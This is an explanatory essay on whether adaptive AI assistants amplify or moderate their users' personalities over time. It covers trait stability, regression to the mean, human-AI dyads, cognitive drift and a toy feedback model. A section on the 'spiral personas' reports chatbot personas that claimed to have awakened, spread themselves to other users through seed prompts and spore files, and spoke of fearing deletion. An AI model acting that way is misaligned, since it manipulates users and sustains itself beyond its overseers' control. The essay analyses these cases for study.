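# Whether AI systems that adapt to their users amplify or moderate those users' personalities over time

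## What personality is, and what amplifying or moderating it would mean

An adaptive assistant is an AI system that changes how it responds to a user based on what it has learned about them. It may remember the user's job, worries and preferred answer length, and adjust its later replies to suit. Those replies influence the user, whose questions change slightly, and the assistant then adapts to the new questions. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to ask whether, over months or years, this exchange makes people's personalities more pronounced, moves them towards the average, or leaves them roughly unchanged.

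Suppose a cautious man of thirty starts consulting an assistant every day. In January he asks about a job offer, a mortgage and a mole on his arm. He likes answers that begin with the risks, and after a few weeks the assistant structures its answers that way. By December he has turned down the job, fixed the mortgage rate for ten years and shown the mole to two doctors. He may have become more cautious, or he may be exactly as cautious as before. He may also have become slightly less cautious, because the assistant's default character (the traits a model shows when it knows nothing about the user) may be calmer than his. Scientific American's *How introverted or extroverted you are may influence how you use AI* similarly asks whether the AI becomes more like us, we become more like it, or we meet somewhere in the middle. The answer depends on what "more cautious" means and how one measures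 it.

### Traits, and the things that resemble them

A personality trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way. Psychologists usually group traits under five broad headings, the Big Five: openness to experience (curiosity, a taste for ideas and art), conscientiousness (order, diligence, self-control), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and trust) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood), whose opposite is emotional stability. *Personality Trait Stability and Change* (Bleidorn, Hopwood and colleagues, 2021), a review of what makes traits change, organises its evidence by these five but acknowledges that some traits do not fit them easily. Caution is a narrower trait that overlaps with at least two of the five, since a cautious person thinks before acting, which is part of conscientiousness, and worries, which is part of neuroticism.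 *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis of studies that followed people over time, found narrow traits less stable than broad ones. If a year with an assistant changes any trait, it is therefore somewhat more likely to be caution than conscientiousness as a whole.

Scores come in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people differ. Someone who scores +1.5 SD on caution is more cautious than about 93 per cent of people.

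A state has the same content as a trait but lasts minutes or hours. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites a range of 18% to 33% for the share of variation in Big Five states that comes from differences between people. The rest comes from the same person behaving differently at different moments. A usually cautious person is sometimes bold, so a measurement taken right after a conversation may reflect a temporary state rather than a trait.

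Self-concept is how a person describes their own traits, and it can shift within an hour while the traits stay the same. In a 2026 experiment, people's self-descriptions moved towards the traits of the AI system they had just discussed personal topics with. This is a problem for the whole field, because the standard way to measure a trait is to ask people to describe themselves. A questionnaire filled in on the day can't show whether a person's traits have changed or only their self-concept. Bleidorn and colleagues regard the reliance on self-report as a limit on nearly everything known about trait change. They add that people may judge themselves against a reference group, such as others of their age, so a real change in the person disappears if the group has changed too. Reports from friends, records of behaviour and a second questionnaire some months later would all help.

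An attitude is an opinion about a particular thing, like the man's view that shares are too risky. He could change his mind about shares and still be cautious about everything else. A habit is something he does in a given situation without deciding to, such as opening the assistant before any purchase over fifty pounds.

Experiments with AI systems mostly measure states, self-concepts, attitudes or habits, because most of them last an hour or a few weeks. Their results still bear indirectly on traits. According to Bleidorn and colleagues, a person who repeats a new state often enough forms a habit, the habit spreads to other kinds of situations, and eventually the trait itself may change. An assistant that made the man hesitate over every purchase would have supplied the first step, but a study that stopped there would not have tested whether the hesitation spreads to his friendships and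 his driving.

### How far adults change anyway

Rank-order stability, one of two ways researchers measure the stability of traits, is the correlation between people's scores at two dates. If it is high, the most cautious person in a group this year will still be among the most cautious in ten years. Bleidorn and colleagues put it at between .4 and .6 over ten years and about .2 over thirty years or more. *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife* (Atherton, Sutin and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,110 Mexican-origin adults for 12 years and found higher correlations, of .66 to .80. In *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?*, the correlations for medical students averaged .68 over their first three years and .56 over six. The students were younger, which fits the general pattern that rank-order stability grows through adulthood and peaks at around sixty.

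The other measure is mean-level change, the change in the group's average. From adolescence onwards, people on average become more conscientious, more agreeable and more emotionally stable. Tucker-Drob and Briley (2015) list this tendency, the maturity principle, among the foundations of lifespan personality psychology. Not every group follows this pattern. The medical students became much more agreeable over six years (+0.72 SD) but less conscientious (−0.25 SD), and the adults whom Atherton and colleagues followed declined slightly on all five traits.

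Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, pooled eight long-running surveys with 166,971 participants to estimate the speed of these movements. From one year of age to the next, the average on each of the Big Five moves by about 0.02 SD, up or down. Between 15 and 90 the movements add up to a net fall of 0.78 SD in extraversion, 0.54 in openness and 0.40 in neuroticism, and a net rise of 0.48 in conscientiousness and 0.22 in agreeableness. (When the same team asked 887 Americans how much various things change over a lifetime, the respondents ranked the Big Five as more fixed than almost anything else on the list, which the surveys contradict.)

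By these figures, an assistant that shifted its users' average by 0.1 SD in a year would be changing them five times as fast as usual. That is not impossible, since Bleidorn and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical treatment changed traits, sometimes substantially and rather quickly. But treatment aims at change, usually with the patient's cooperation, and the non-clinical programmes in their review followed people for six months at most, so nobody knows how much of the effect lasts. Ordinary life events have small effects that researchers struggle to replicate, and even becoming a parent has little effect on the Big Five.

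The yearly figure is also an average, so changes in opposite directions by different people cancel out. The dispute about amplification concerns those individual changes.

### The corresponsive principle

In the early 2000s the psychologists Avshalom Caspi and Brent Roberts proposed the corresponsive principle, a mechanism by which people could become more like themselves. People end up in situations that suit their traits, partly by choice and partly because others select them. Those situations reward the traits, which then deepen. A person in an unsuitable situation, such as a shy man in telephone sales, feels out of place and tries to leave, so the situation has less time to change him.

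The first test was Roberts, Caspi and Moffitt's *Work Experiences and Personality Development in Young Adulthood* (2003). It followed 910 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973, who completed a personality questionnaire at 18 and again at 26, when they also described their jobs. The study examined which traits at 18 predicted which features of the job at 26, and whether those features were associated with change in the same traits. For example, teenagers who scored higher on alienation, the sense that others mistreat and betray you, tended to end up in lower-status work (a correlation of −.32). People in lower-status work were in turn more alienated at 26 than their scores at 18 predicted (a standardised coefficient of −.17 between status and alienation). The study paired each of 14 personality scales with each of 7 features of work, and in 81 of the 98 pairs the two associations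 ran in the same direction.

That count somewhat overstates the support for the principle. A pair also counted as agreeing when the trait predicted nothing and nothing changed, and about half of the 98 predictive links were too weak to matter by the study's own standard. Harm avoidance, the scale closest to our cautious man, for example, had no meaningful link with any feature of work in either direction, and so added seven agreements. A second test, which compared the sizes of the links instead of counting them, is stronger evidence, with a correlation of .87 between the two sets. Still, the effects were modest, all the data came from the participants' own reports, and the job and the second personality score date from the same year, so some people may have changed first and found the job afterwards.

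There is also evidence against the principle, at least for older adults. In a conference abstract, *Person-Environment Fit Underlying Personality Development in Middle and Late Adulthood*, Beam and Sharp (2024) report that Swedish twins aged 36 to 91 kept their differences or grew more alike in neuroticism, extraversion and openness. If suitable situations deepened traits, twins who differed a little at forty should have differed more at sixty, after twenty years in different niches. Beam and Sharp conclude that niche-picking describes the data better: people choose surroundings that suit them, and those surroundings keep their traits stable. Age could explain why the two studies differ, since young adults' traits change most. But the twin result means that a good fit between person and surroundings does not by itself imply amplification, since it may just as well keep traits stable.

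*Victimization experiences and the stabilization of victim sensitivity* distinguishes four ways in which people and their surroundings come to fit each other, and the cautious man could do all four with an assistant in one evening. He reads a neutral reply as a warning (a reactive transaction). His anxious wording draws out an answer full of caveats (evocative). He asks the assistant instead of his brother, who would tell him to stop worrying (selective). He instructs it always to list the dangers first (manipulative). An adaptive assistant offers much more room for this than a job does, because he can change the assistant with one sentence, while a job has demands of its own and most employers will not redesign it to suit one man's anxiety.

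There is a decent argument by analogy that the corresponsive principle applies unusually well to assistants. The argument is weak at its middle step, which requires the situation to reward the trait. An assistant that lists the risks and then calmly explains how small they are does what the man asked but hardly rewards his caution. The evidence above also doesn't involve AI. Matthews and Bliuc (2026), in *Personality, identity, and Artificial Intelligence*, expect personality and AI use to influence each other, but they describe research on the new AI-related personality measures as typically cross-sectional, meaning that it compares different people at one point in time. They leave open whether adaptive systems stabilize or narrow people's social identities.

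### Four outcomes that go by the name of amplification

The word "amplification" fits best when a person who already differs from the average moves further from it in the same direction. For example, a cautious man might go from 1.5 to 1.8 standard deviations (SD) above the average for caution. The average has to be the current one, because if everybody becomes 0.3 SD more cautious, perhaps in a recession, his score rises but he stands out no more than before.

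A second outcome is that people grow further apart, which widens the spread of scores across the population. *Personality and peer groups in adolescence* describes the corresponsive principle, by which impulsive youngsters choose impulsive friends, the friends encourage the impulsiveness, and differences between young people widen. If every individual moves outward, the spread must grow, but it can also grow when they don't. Suppose users' scores start with a standard deviation of 1, and each score then shifts by a random amount, unrelated to where it started, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The spread rises to about 1.04 (the square root of 1 + 0.09), yet cautious users are as likely to have become bolder as more cautious.

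Personality can also become more rigid. Whole trait theory, as *The Dirichlet Dual Response Model* summarises it, treats a trait as the distribution of a person's states, and both the centre and the width of that distribution are stable features of the person. The man in our example might keep the same average but vary less around it, so that he no longer had bold afternoons and was moderately wary about every decision, whether it concerned a pension or a sandwich. His friends would probably notice and might well say that he had become more himself. An ordinary questionnaire would miss the change because it collects only one answer per item, which reflects something like the centre.

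Lastly, a person may achieve more in their own style while their traits stay the same. With the assistant's help, the man compares eleven insurance policies instead of his usual three. He is more effective at being cautious, but his score stays at +1.5. Someone who looked only at his spreadsheets and warranties would see more caution and could easily mistake this for a change in him. Many people would welcome this outcome but object to the other three, so anyone who argues that personalised AI "amplifies who you are" needs to specify which of the four they mean.

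### Moderation towards what?

Moderation in the strict sense means that a user's personality moves towards the average of other people's. The same movement can also lead to either of two other endpoints.

Users may be drawn towards the assistant's default character rather than towards the average person. Suppose the average person scores 0 on a scale of caution, the assistant scores +0.8, and a year of conversation moves each user a fifth of the way towards the assistant. A cautious user goes from +1.5 to +1.36 and a reckless one from −1.5 to −1.04. Both changes look like moderation, because both users end up closer to the average. But a user who began at +0.3 ends at +0.40, further from the average than before. A study therefore needs to include users who start between the average and the assistant, since a pull towards the average would lower their scores and a pull towards the assistant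 would raise them. If it recruits only people at the extremes, it can't tell the two apart. A pull towards one widely used assistant would also shift the human average, whereas a pull towards that average would leave it where it is.

The other destination is the person's own ideal. Bleidorn and colleagues note that many people want to be more conscientious and that some may manage it, provided they do things that exercise the trait. Becoming more conscientious would move a disorganised person towards the average, but it would move someone who is at +1 and wants to be at +1.5 further away from it. An assistant that faithfully served both wishes would therefore moderate one user and amplify the other. Trait scores can show which way a user changed, but not whether the user wanted the change.

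### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean can lead even a study with the right definitions to report moderation where none took place. Francis Galton noticed this statistical effect more than a century ago in the heights of parents and their children.

A questionnaire score has two parts. Write it as X = T + E, where T is the person's true level and E is whatever pushed the answers up or down that day, such as a bad night or a misread item. The reliability of the test is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true levels:

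reliability = var(T) / var(X)

For example, a user scores +1.5 in January on a test with a reliability of 0.8 and an average score of 0. Many more people have a true level slightly below +1.5 than slightly above it, so chance has more often raised a score of +1.5 than lowered it. The best estimate of the user's true level is therefore 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Chance is equally likely to raise or lower the second score, so the expected score in December is also +1.2.

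The man appears to have lost 0.3 SD of caution, although he hasn't changed. That is about fifteen times the 0.02 SD by which trait averages normally move in a year. For the same reason, a reckless user who first scores −1.5 is expected to score −1.2 the second time. Together, the two results look like good evidence that the assistant makes cautious users bolder and reckless users more careful. The effect is larger when tests are less reliable. The scales in the Dunedin study had reliabilities between .63 and .89, and at .63 the man's expected second score is about +0.95. The effect can also hide amplification. If the assistant had made the man more cautious by 0.2 SD, his expected second score would be +1.4, still lower than his first.

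People's positions relative to one another also change for reasons other than noise, and any correlation below 1 between the two dates has the same effect. Among the medical students, whose scores had an average correlation of .56 over six years, someone who starts at +1.5 should on average finish at about +0.84 relative to the group.

Ostermann, Willich and Lüdtke (2008), in *Regression toward the mean*, warn that readers of medical studies without a control group are likely to mistake regression toward the mean for a real effect of treatment. McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff (2014), in *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption*, looked for regression in a cohort study that tested no treatment, in which 967 New Zealanders reported their drinking twice, six months apart. The higher a person's first score was, the more it tended to fall.

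The remedy is a randomly chosen control group with the same range of starting scores. Its members take the same test on the same two dates but do not get the assistant. They regress as much as the assistant's users do, so the difference between the groups is the assistant's effect. If controls who started at +1.5 finish at +1.2 and users who started at the same score finish at +1.35, the assistant has amplified caution by 0.15, even though both groups' scores fell. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* makes the same point about medical programmes, where regression to the mean can be mistaken for success if there is no equivalent comparison group.

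Comparing users with people who have no assistant measures the effect of having one, including the effect of its default character. Giving the controls the same assistant with its memory switched off measures the effect of adaptation, which is what the question about feedback requires. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, written for trials of pain treatment, suggests measuring people several times before the start, so that one odd day counts for less, and grouping them by starting score before assigning them at random. Both suggestions apply here. Its other suggestion, to give each person both conditions in turn, works badly when the effect of the first may last, as a change in traits might.

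Even without controls, a simple way to distinguish real moderation from regression to the mean is to compare the spread of everyone's scores before and after. Pure regression to the mean leaves the spread unchanged, because while some extreme scores move back towards the average, chance moves other people's scores away from it. A real pull towards the middle narrows the spread. A study that reports only what happened to its extreme scorers omits this comparison.

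### How an assistant adapts

An assistant may adapt through more than one channel, so "memory switched off" can mean several things. In *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, distinguishes a system's own character and voice, which it may show to every user, from the features that fit it to one person. Those features make an assistant adaptive.

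The simplest channel is the current conversation. The model receives the earlier messages with each new one, so an anxious opening affects all the replies that follow. In a system without memory, the influence ends with the chat. Stored memories extend it to later conversations. The system saves details from past conversations, sometimes without the user asking (as Meta AI can), and retrieves the relevant ones, so a mole mentioned in one conversation can come up again in another. A written profile is a description of the user that the model receives at the start of every conversation. Users may write it themselves in the settings, or the system may compile it from what they have said. Until someone edits it, a profile that reads "prefers to hear about risks first" will affect answers about holiday plans as much as answers about mortgages.

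Training on user feedback, by contrast, alters the model itself. A developer collects judgements about which answers people prefer and adjusts the model to produce more answers like those. The developer can do this for a single user, which is adaptation in the full sense. When the developer pools the judgements of many users, the model's default character changes for all of them, so a cautious man's approval of cautious answers slightly affects the advice that strangers get.

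## The user and the assistant considered as a pair

Once an assistant adapts to its user, what each does next depends partly on what the other has just done. Some researchers therefore treat the two as one unit, a human-AI dyad, much as psychologists treat couples and friends. The label is useful only if some outcomes depend on the particular combination of user and model, not just on each separately.

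Suppose researchers recruit a large group of cautious people and an equally large group of reckless ones, and give each person one of two assistants at random. One assistant is calm with everybody. The other mirrors its user, which means that it takes on the user's traits, style or opinions. A year later the researchers compare everyone with similar people who had no assistant, and find these changes in caution (the numbers are invented):

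| | Calm assistant | Mirroring assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious users | −0.1 SD | +0.2 SD |
| Reckless users | +0.1 SD | −0.2 SD |

The average effect of each assistant is zero, so anyone who knew only which assistant a person had would predict no change. Anyone who knew only that the person was cautious would predict a rise of 0.05 SD, which is far too small for half of the cautious users and in the wrong direction for the rest. In general,

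change = overall average + effect of the user + effect of the assistant + effect of the pairing

For a cautious user with the mirroring assistant, the sum is 0 + 0.05 + 0 + 0.15 = 0.20, so three quarters of the change comes from the pairing, the last term. If that term were always close to zero, researchers could study users and models separately and add the results.

The outcome may also depend on the history of the exchange. The table bases its prediction on two facts available in January, the user's caution and the assistant's tendency to mirror. But suppose the cautious man first asks about the mole, and the assistant stores a note that he worries about his health. Had he first asked about a motorcycle, the note might have said that he enjoys adventure. By December the two assistants could be quite different, and perhaps he would be too. In that case, a researcher would need the conversations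 to predict the result. Researchers can easily test this on the assistant's side by starting as many fresh copies as they like, but they can't return the man to his January state and repeat the year.

### Tools, notebooks and recommenders

A tool can change its user without the two forming a pair. A violinist develops calluses from playing, but the violin does not respond to the calluses. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) argues that chatbots blur the boundary between using a tool and dealing with somebody, because a chatbot is both a source of information and a partner in conversation.

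The extended mind is the philosophical thesis that things outside the head can be part of a person's mind. The usual example is a forgetful man who always carries a notebook and trusts it as others trust their memory. On this view, the man and the notebook make up one mind. A dyad, by contrast, has two parts that influence each other. The distinction matters because if the assistant were part of the cautious man's mind, it would make little sense to ask whether it had changed him. Unlike a notebook, which gives back only what its owner put into it, an assistant answers with sentences its user never wrote.

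A recommender, which picks the next video or post, is the hardest case to distinguish from an assistant. It also has a feedback loop, because it adapts to a viewer, who then watches different things. But it chooses among items that other people made for an audience. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues point out that such systems mostly retrieve, filter and rank, whereas a chatbot composes a reply for one person, keeps the history of the conversation and mirrors social cues. A chatbot can therefore affect how the user frames the next question as well as what the user reads. The exchange is also private, so nobody else sees the advice and objects to it. These are differences of degree. A recommender that wrote its own posts for each viewer would come close to forming dyads.

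### Two people talking

People change each other's self-concepts too, apparently within minutes. In *Self-views converge during enjoyable conversations*, Welker, Wheatley and colleagues (2024) put 96 people into groups of four and had each person talk to each of the others in the group for ten minutes. Participants rated themselves on 60 traits before and after. Partners tended to describe themselves more similarly after talking. The more similar their self-descriptions became, the more they had enjoyed the conversation and wanted to talk again. This effect depended on both partners changing how they described themselves.

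The experiment had no control group, and *Not only self-views but also any ratings converge without conversations* (Izuma and Kakinuma, 2025) showed that people's self-ratings can converge even when they don't talk to each other. Two strangers' self-descriptions are already slightly similar, since most people would sooner call themselves kind than cruel. Random noise in their first answers hides part of this similarity. People answer more consistently the second time, so the noise shrinks and more of the similarity shows, although neither person's self-view has changed. Izuma and Kakinuma reproduced this effect in a simulation and then in an online study in which people rated themselves repeatedly and did arithmetic in between. In a second study, ratings of how desirable the same traits were also converged without conversation.

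(The same artefact can mislead anyone who checks for regression to the mean by comparing the spread of scores before and after. Less noisy second answers narrow the spread although nobody has moved, so that check needs a control group as well.)

Welker, Wheatley and Meyer (2025), in *Reply to Izuma and Kakinuma*, then added the missing control group of 64 people who rated themselves twice, at least a day apart, without having the conversations. These people converged too, so part of the original result was noise. But those who had talked converged more, by 0.54 SD over all their conversations and by 0.28 SD after the first one. The comparison isn't a proper experiment, because the control group came later and people weren't randomly assigned. Still, it is reasonable to believe that a conversation between strangers makes their self-concepts slightly more alike.

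The reply also reports that after a single conversation, people described themselves in more typical terms than before (a shift of 0.35 SD). The control group's shift was smaller and could have been due to chance, but the difference between the groups only just reached statistical significance. If the result holds up, ordinary conversation between people already moderates their self-concepts, and an assistant's influence would add to that effect or replace some of it.

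Convergence is harder to interpret when one partner is an AI assistant. A model that mirrors its user can adopt a new manner in one reply, so the two could sound more and more alike without the user changing at all. A study of human-AI dyads therefore has to measure each partner separately, because a similarity score doesn't show which one changed.

### Partners who bring out an ideal

Close partners can influence each other for years, but they don't necessarily grow alike. *Close partner as sculptor of the ideal self* (Drigotas, Rusbult and colleagues, 1999) describes the Michelangelo phenomenon, named after the sculptor's idea that he only uncovers a figure already in the stone. When someone's partner sees and treats them as the person they would like to be, they move towards that ideal. *The Michelangelo Phenomenon* (Rusbult, Finkel and Kumashiro, 2009), a review of this research, gives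 the example of Mary, who wants to be more sociable. At a dinner party, her partner John steers the conversation so that she tells one of her best stories. Small adjustments like this, repeated over years, can become a stable part of her.

John could also be nice to Mary without helping her. In one of the studies that Rusbult and colleagues review, people rated how desirable 25 attributes were in general, how much each belonged to their own ideal, and how much their partner encouraged it. Encouragement that matched a person's ideal predicted movement towards it, but encouragement of generally desirable attributes did not. If Mary wants to be fit, praise for her clothes is pleasant but doesn't help her get fit. When people pushed their own ideal onto a partner, which the review calls the Pygmalion phenomenon, the relationship tended to be worse and the partner tended to have lower well-being.

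This evidence is weaker than the review's confident language suggests. In the most persuasive study, researchers filmed married couples discussing a goal, had trained coders rate how supportive each partner was, and asked four months later whether the other had achieved it. People with more supportive partners tended to report more success. But the study was still unpublished at the time of the review, the participants judged their own success, and it is easier to support someone who is already making progress. Drigotas (2002), in *The Michelangelo phenomenon and personal well-being*, found strong links between this kind of support and well-being, but measured both at the same time. The follow-up two months later recorded only whether the couple had split up. Many of the goals, such as finishing medical school or learning Dutch, can also be achieved without any change in personality.

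The review's distinctions are the main thing that makes it useful for thinking about assistants. Suppose the cautious man would like to be bolder. An assistant could ask which job he would take if he trusted his own judgement, and help him take it. It could praise his thoroughness, which he would enjoy but which would leave him as cautious as before, or more so. Or it could follow its default character and treat him as a calm person who wants balanced information, whatever he hopes to become. All three might seem supportive to him, but the first moves him toward his own ideal, the second can amplify his caution, and the third moves him toward the assistant's defaults. The assistant can aim at his ideal only if he has said what it is or the system has guessed correctly, and a record of which answers he liked isn't enough to tell whether they reflect who he is or who he wants to be.

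### Where the human comparison breaks down

By Friday, a friend who saw the cautious man on Tuesday has been to work, quarrelled with a sister and heard about somebody who changed jobs and was delighted. Some of what the friend brings to their next conversation has nothing to do with the man, and it regularly breaks whatever pattern the two have settled into. An assistant can search the web and draw on its training, but nothing happens to it between conversations unless the developer updates it.

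An assistant also loses nothing by agreeing. If the man's wife agrees that he should turn down the job, she has to live on the lower salary, so her agreement is informative because she had a reason to withhold it. The philosopher Muriel Leuenberger observes in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* that people build their self-image from such reactions. If others laugh at your jokes, you may come to think that you are funny. That inference is sound as long as they sometimes don't laugh. If an assistant finds everybody funny, its reaction isn't evidence that a particular user is, but a user who sees only his own conversations can't easily tell.

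The third difference is that one model takes part in millions of pairs at once. The stored memories and written profile belong to a single user and adapt to that user. The underlying model and its default character are common to all users and stay the same until the next update, which changes them for everyone on the same day. A thousand human couples contain two thousand different people, but a thousand users of one assistant all have largely the same partner. However many of those users a study recruited, it could not separate the effects of having an assistant from the effects of that particular model, so researchers would need to study several models.

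Some of these differences make amplification more likely, because an assistant that brings nothing from outside the pair and loses nothing by agreeing offers less resistance to a user's tendencies. But when very different people use the same assistant, they are exposed to the same habits of speech and thought, which should make them more alike.

### Entanglement and drift

In February 2026, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues described how a person and an adaptive system keep influencing each other over a long time, which they call entanglement. Their argument for why it matters has three premises: people's existing beliefs affect what they ask and how they ask it; people hand over mental effort to the system and tend to trust its answers; and the system fits its answers to the person's stated and inferred preferences. They conclude that the exchange gradually becomes smoother, and that the person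 keeps exploring some alternatives, loses sight of others, and grows more confident without learning anything new.

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues call the result drift, a gradual and often unnoticed move from a baseline to a state the person would not normally have reached alone. In cognitive drift, the person's beliefs, confidence or standards of evidence change. In behavioural drift, the person checks less, delegates more or makes different decisions outside the chat. The cautious man might come to regard fixed mortgages as the only sensible kind (cognitive), stop comparing offers (behavioural) and then tell his brother to fix his rate as well. The researchers expect this last step to matter because it carries the effects of one pair to people who don't use an assistant. They stress that drift can be useful, as when somebody learns a skill, and that it doesn't depend on false answers. A series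 of accurate replies about risk could also narrow the man's view.

The framework is a proposal without new data, and some parts are more convincing than others. Its definition of drift is useful for research because drift is defined relative to what the person would have become without the assistant, which again calls for a control group. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues also want experiments that follow user-assistant pairs over repeated conversations instead of testing single replies. They want measures of what people search for, verify and do, since users who don't notice their own drift can hardly report it.

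The weak point is the prediction that inquiry narrows around what the person already believes. It depends heavily on the third premise, that the system fits its answers to the user. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues concede in a footnote that models also have their own biases and make things up, so they will not only confirm what users think. They regard this as irrelevant to their main point, but it is very relevant to amplification. If such a bias pulls all users towards the assistant's default character, entanglement could produce plenty of drift without amplifying users' own tendencies. The framework also deals with beliefs and habits, and leaves open whether either becomes a trait.

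The framework suggests some simple routines for users who want to notice drift. They could decide before starting whether the system is a tool, an adviser or a friend, and ask for the strongest counterargument when they feel unusually sure. They could also stop when they notice themselves repeatedly rephrasing the same question, and check one independent source before acting on anything important. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues offer these routines as things to test, and it is an open question whether people would keep them up for a year.

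### The spiral personas

In 2025 some ChatGPT users began to call themselves and their assistants "dyads" without prompting from psychologists. Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, came across them while investigating reports that chatbots had caused psychosis. She went through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, without using AI. She concluded that psychosis was the exception and that users much more often believed that a particular persona, a character the model presents in conversation, had "awakened", and then devoted a great deal of time to it.

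The cases were surprisingly similar. Typically, a user reported an awakening in April 2025, introduced the persona on Reddit in May and soon posted about little else. The pair then began a project. Many pairs spread "seeds", short prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chats, or "spores", files for restoring a particular persona later. Others wrote manifestos or campaigned for AI rights. The same themes kept recurring, especially spirals, recursion and the persona's own consciousness, often with strings of alchemical symbols. By July, the AI was writing nearly everything some accounts posted. The users included grandmothers, teenage boys, homeless addicts and successful software developers. Heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or neurodivergence, brain injury and an interest in mysticism seemed to make a case more likely.

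Mirroring doesn't easily explain the common themes. If assistants only mirrored their users, a developer and a grandmother should have ended up with very different personas. Adele Lopez adds that some users were upset to find what they took for their own insights in other people's posts, which suggests that they hadn't knowingly copied them. She thinks the few personas that opposed the whole spiral movement merely mirrored their users' opinions.

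The timing also suggests that the part of the assistant that is the same for all users mattered more than the part that adapts to each one. Nearly all the cases began with GPT-4o, the model that answered most ChatGPT queries at the time. The wave started at the beginning of April, before the 10 April update that let ChatGPT remember past chats, although users often credited that update. Adele Lopez thinks an update to the model on 27 March is the more likely cause. Memory may have kept these relationships going even if it didn't start them.

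The model can't be the whole explanation either. By Adele Lopez's rough figures, more than 120 million people a day were using GPT-4o, and even several thousand spiral personas would be a tiny fraction of that. Something about the user or the conversation made the difference. We would expect this if the pairing has a large effect, so the case illustrates fairly well why it is useful to consider the user and the assistant as a pair.

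This is not yet proof, because the users may have had more in common than the model. In the few transcripts that Adele Lopez found, the user had often begun with a seed prompt. When she tried several seed prompts on a later model, they produced the same kind of persona about half the time. Two strangers who paste in the same prompt will get similar personas because the prompt is the same. Users can also pick up a seed's themes indirectly, so a user might sincerely believe that he had thought of the spiral himself. A better test would give the same model to new users who had never seen the forums, and give those users' opening messages to other models.

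Adele Lopez compares the harmful cases to parasitism and regards the persona as the active party. One can object that what spreads from chat to chat is a pattern of text and ideas, which can exist in a prompt, a forum post or a person's memory. The persona is only how that pattern appears when a model runs it, as a cough is a symptom of a virus. A persona's kindness would then be poor evidence that the pattern is harmless, since a gentle character that speaks movingly about its fear of deletion may spread better than a rude one. On this view, pairs resemble each other because the pattern has spread between them, and no deep fact about the model or its users is needed to explain the similarity. If copying and selection drive the process, distinct varieties should develop for different routes, some suited to long relationships and others to rapid spread on a forum. If the personas stay uniform,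 the objection is much weaker.

Both versions leave out why people cooperate. A commenter on Adele Lopez's post compared it to a description of Christianity that treats the Bible as an infectious text and never mentions that Christians believe it. Someone who thinks a conscious being is asking for help will naturally post on its behalf, and this may be misguided altruism more than infection. Lopez replied that many users also enjoyed the sense of importance the persona had encouraged in them. If either is right, predicting what a pair will do requires knowing what the user believes the assistant is.

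The accounts suggest that people changed, but they don't settle what changed. For months, people stopped posting about their old interests. Some had already been interested in mysticism and became more so, which looks like amplification. Others had once sneered at AI enthusiasts and ended up with the same spirals, which looks more like a pull towards a character that the model could produce. Activity cooled from August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for a few days, and many users began to return to their earlier subjects. Personality traits would probably not fade so quickly, so what changed is better described as habits and beliefs.

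Even that is uncertain, because the sample includes only people who chose to post. It leaves out those who had a quiet and pleasant relationship with an assistant, or who tried a seed once and got bored. Adele Lopez was looking for a pattern and does not report how many accounts failed to fit it, and nobody had measured these users' traits beforehand. The most dramatic accounts are also the least informative about their owners, because once the AI was writing every comment, the comments could no longer show how much the person had changed.

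## When a feedback loop amplifies, settles or dampens

Some feedback loops run away, as the spiral personas seemed to, but many settle. A thermostat and its radiator hold a room at one temperature, while a microphone too close to its loudspeaker produces a howl. A user and an adaptive assistant could behave either way, and a small model helps show what determines which. The model uses invented numbers, so it is an illustration and not a finding about real users.

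### A model with two pulls

Let x be the distance between the user's level of caution and that of the assistant's default character. Without the assistant, everything else in the user's life (his job, family and temperament) would hold him at some distance b. Each week these influences close a fraction r of the gap between x and b.

The assistant pulls him towards the way it behaves with him. That depends on the mirroring ratio g, which is how far the assistant departs from its default character divided by how far the user departs from it. With a user at distance x, the assistant behaves like a person at distance gx, and each week it closes a fraction k of the gap between the user and that person. Adding the two pulls gives

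change in x per week = k(g − 1)x + r(b − x)

and x stops changing where they cancel:

resting point = rb / (r + k(1 − g))

The formula holds only while the denominator is positive. Suppose the user starts at b = 1, the level his life keeps him at, and the two pulls are equally strong, with k = r = 0.05.

| Mirroring ratio g | x after 4 weeks | x after a year | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always the default character) | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
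| 0.5 (partial mirroring) | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 (faithful mirroring) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 (exaggeration) | 1.10 | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| 2 (stronger exaggeration) | 1.20 | 3.60 | none |

In this model, an assistant that mirrors its user exactly has no effect, because its position always matches his and so exerts no pull. One that mirrors him partially adapts to him but still moderates him, because its position lies between his and its default character. Only exaggeration pushes him outwards. At g = 2 this push cancels the restoring pull, and x grows by 0.05 every week without limit. Nobody becomes infinitely cautious, so something outside the equation would have to stop the growth. In general, the resting point disappears once g reaches 1 + r/k.

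A short experiment could mislead because exaggeration and partial mirroring look equal and opposite in the four-week column, where they have moved the user by +0.10 and −0.09. Yet exaggeration has a resting point a full unit above the start, while the one for partial mirroring is a third of a unit below it. The user gets halfway to the resting point in about nine weeks with partial mirroring and about twenty-seven with exaggeration, because exaggeration weakens the force that brings the user to rest.

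Losing other company strengthens either effect. Suppose the man stops calling his brother and sees less of his friends, so that r falls to 0.025, while the assistant stays the same. A partial mirror with g = 0.5 now brings him to 0.5 instead of 0.67. A mildly exaggerating one with g = 1.25 takes him to 2 instead of 1.33. At g = 1.5, he no longer settles at all, where before he settled at 2. If heavy use crowds out the brother, r falls as the man uses the assistant more, and a loop that settled at first could later stop settling.

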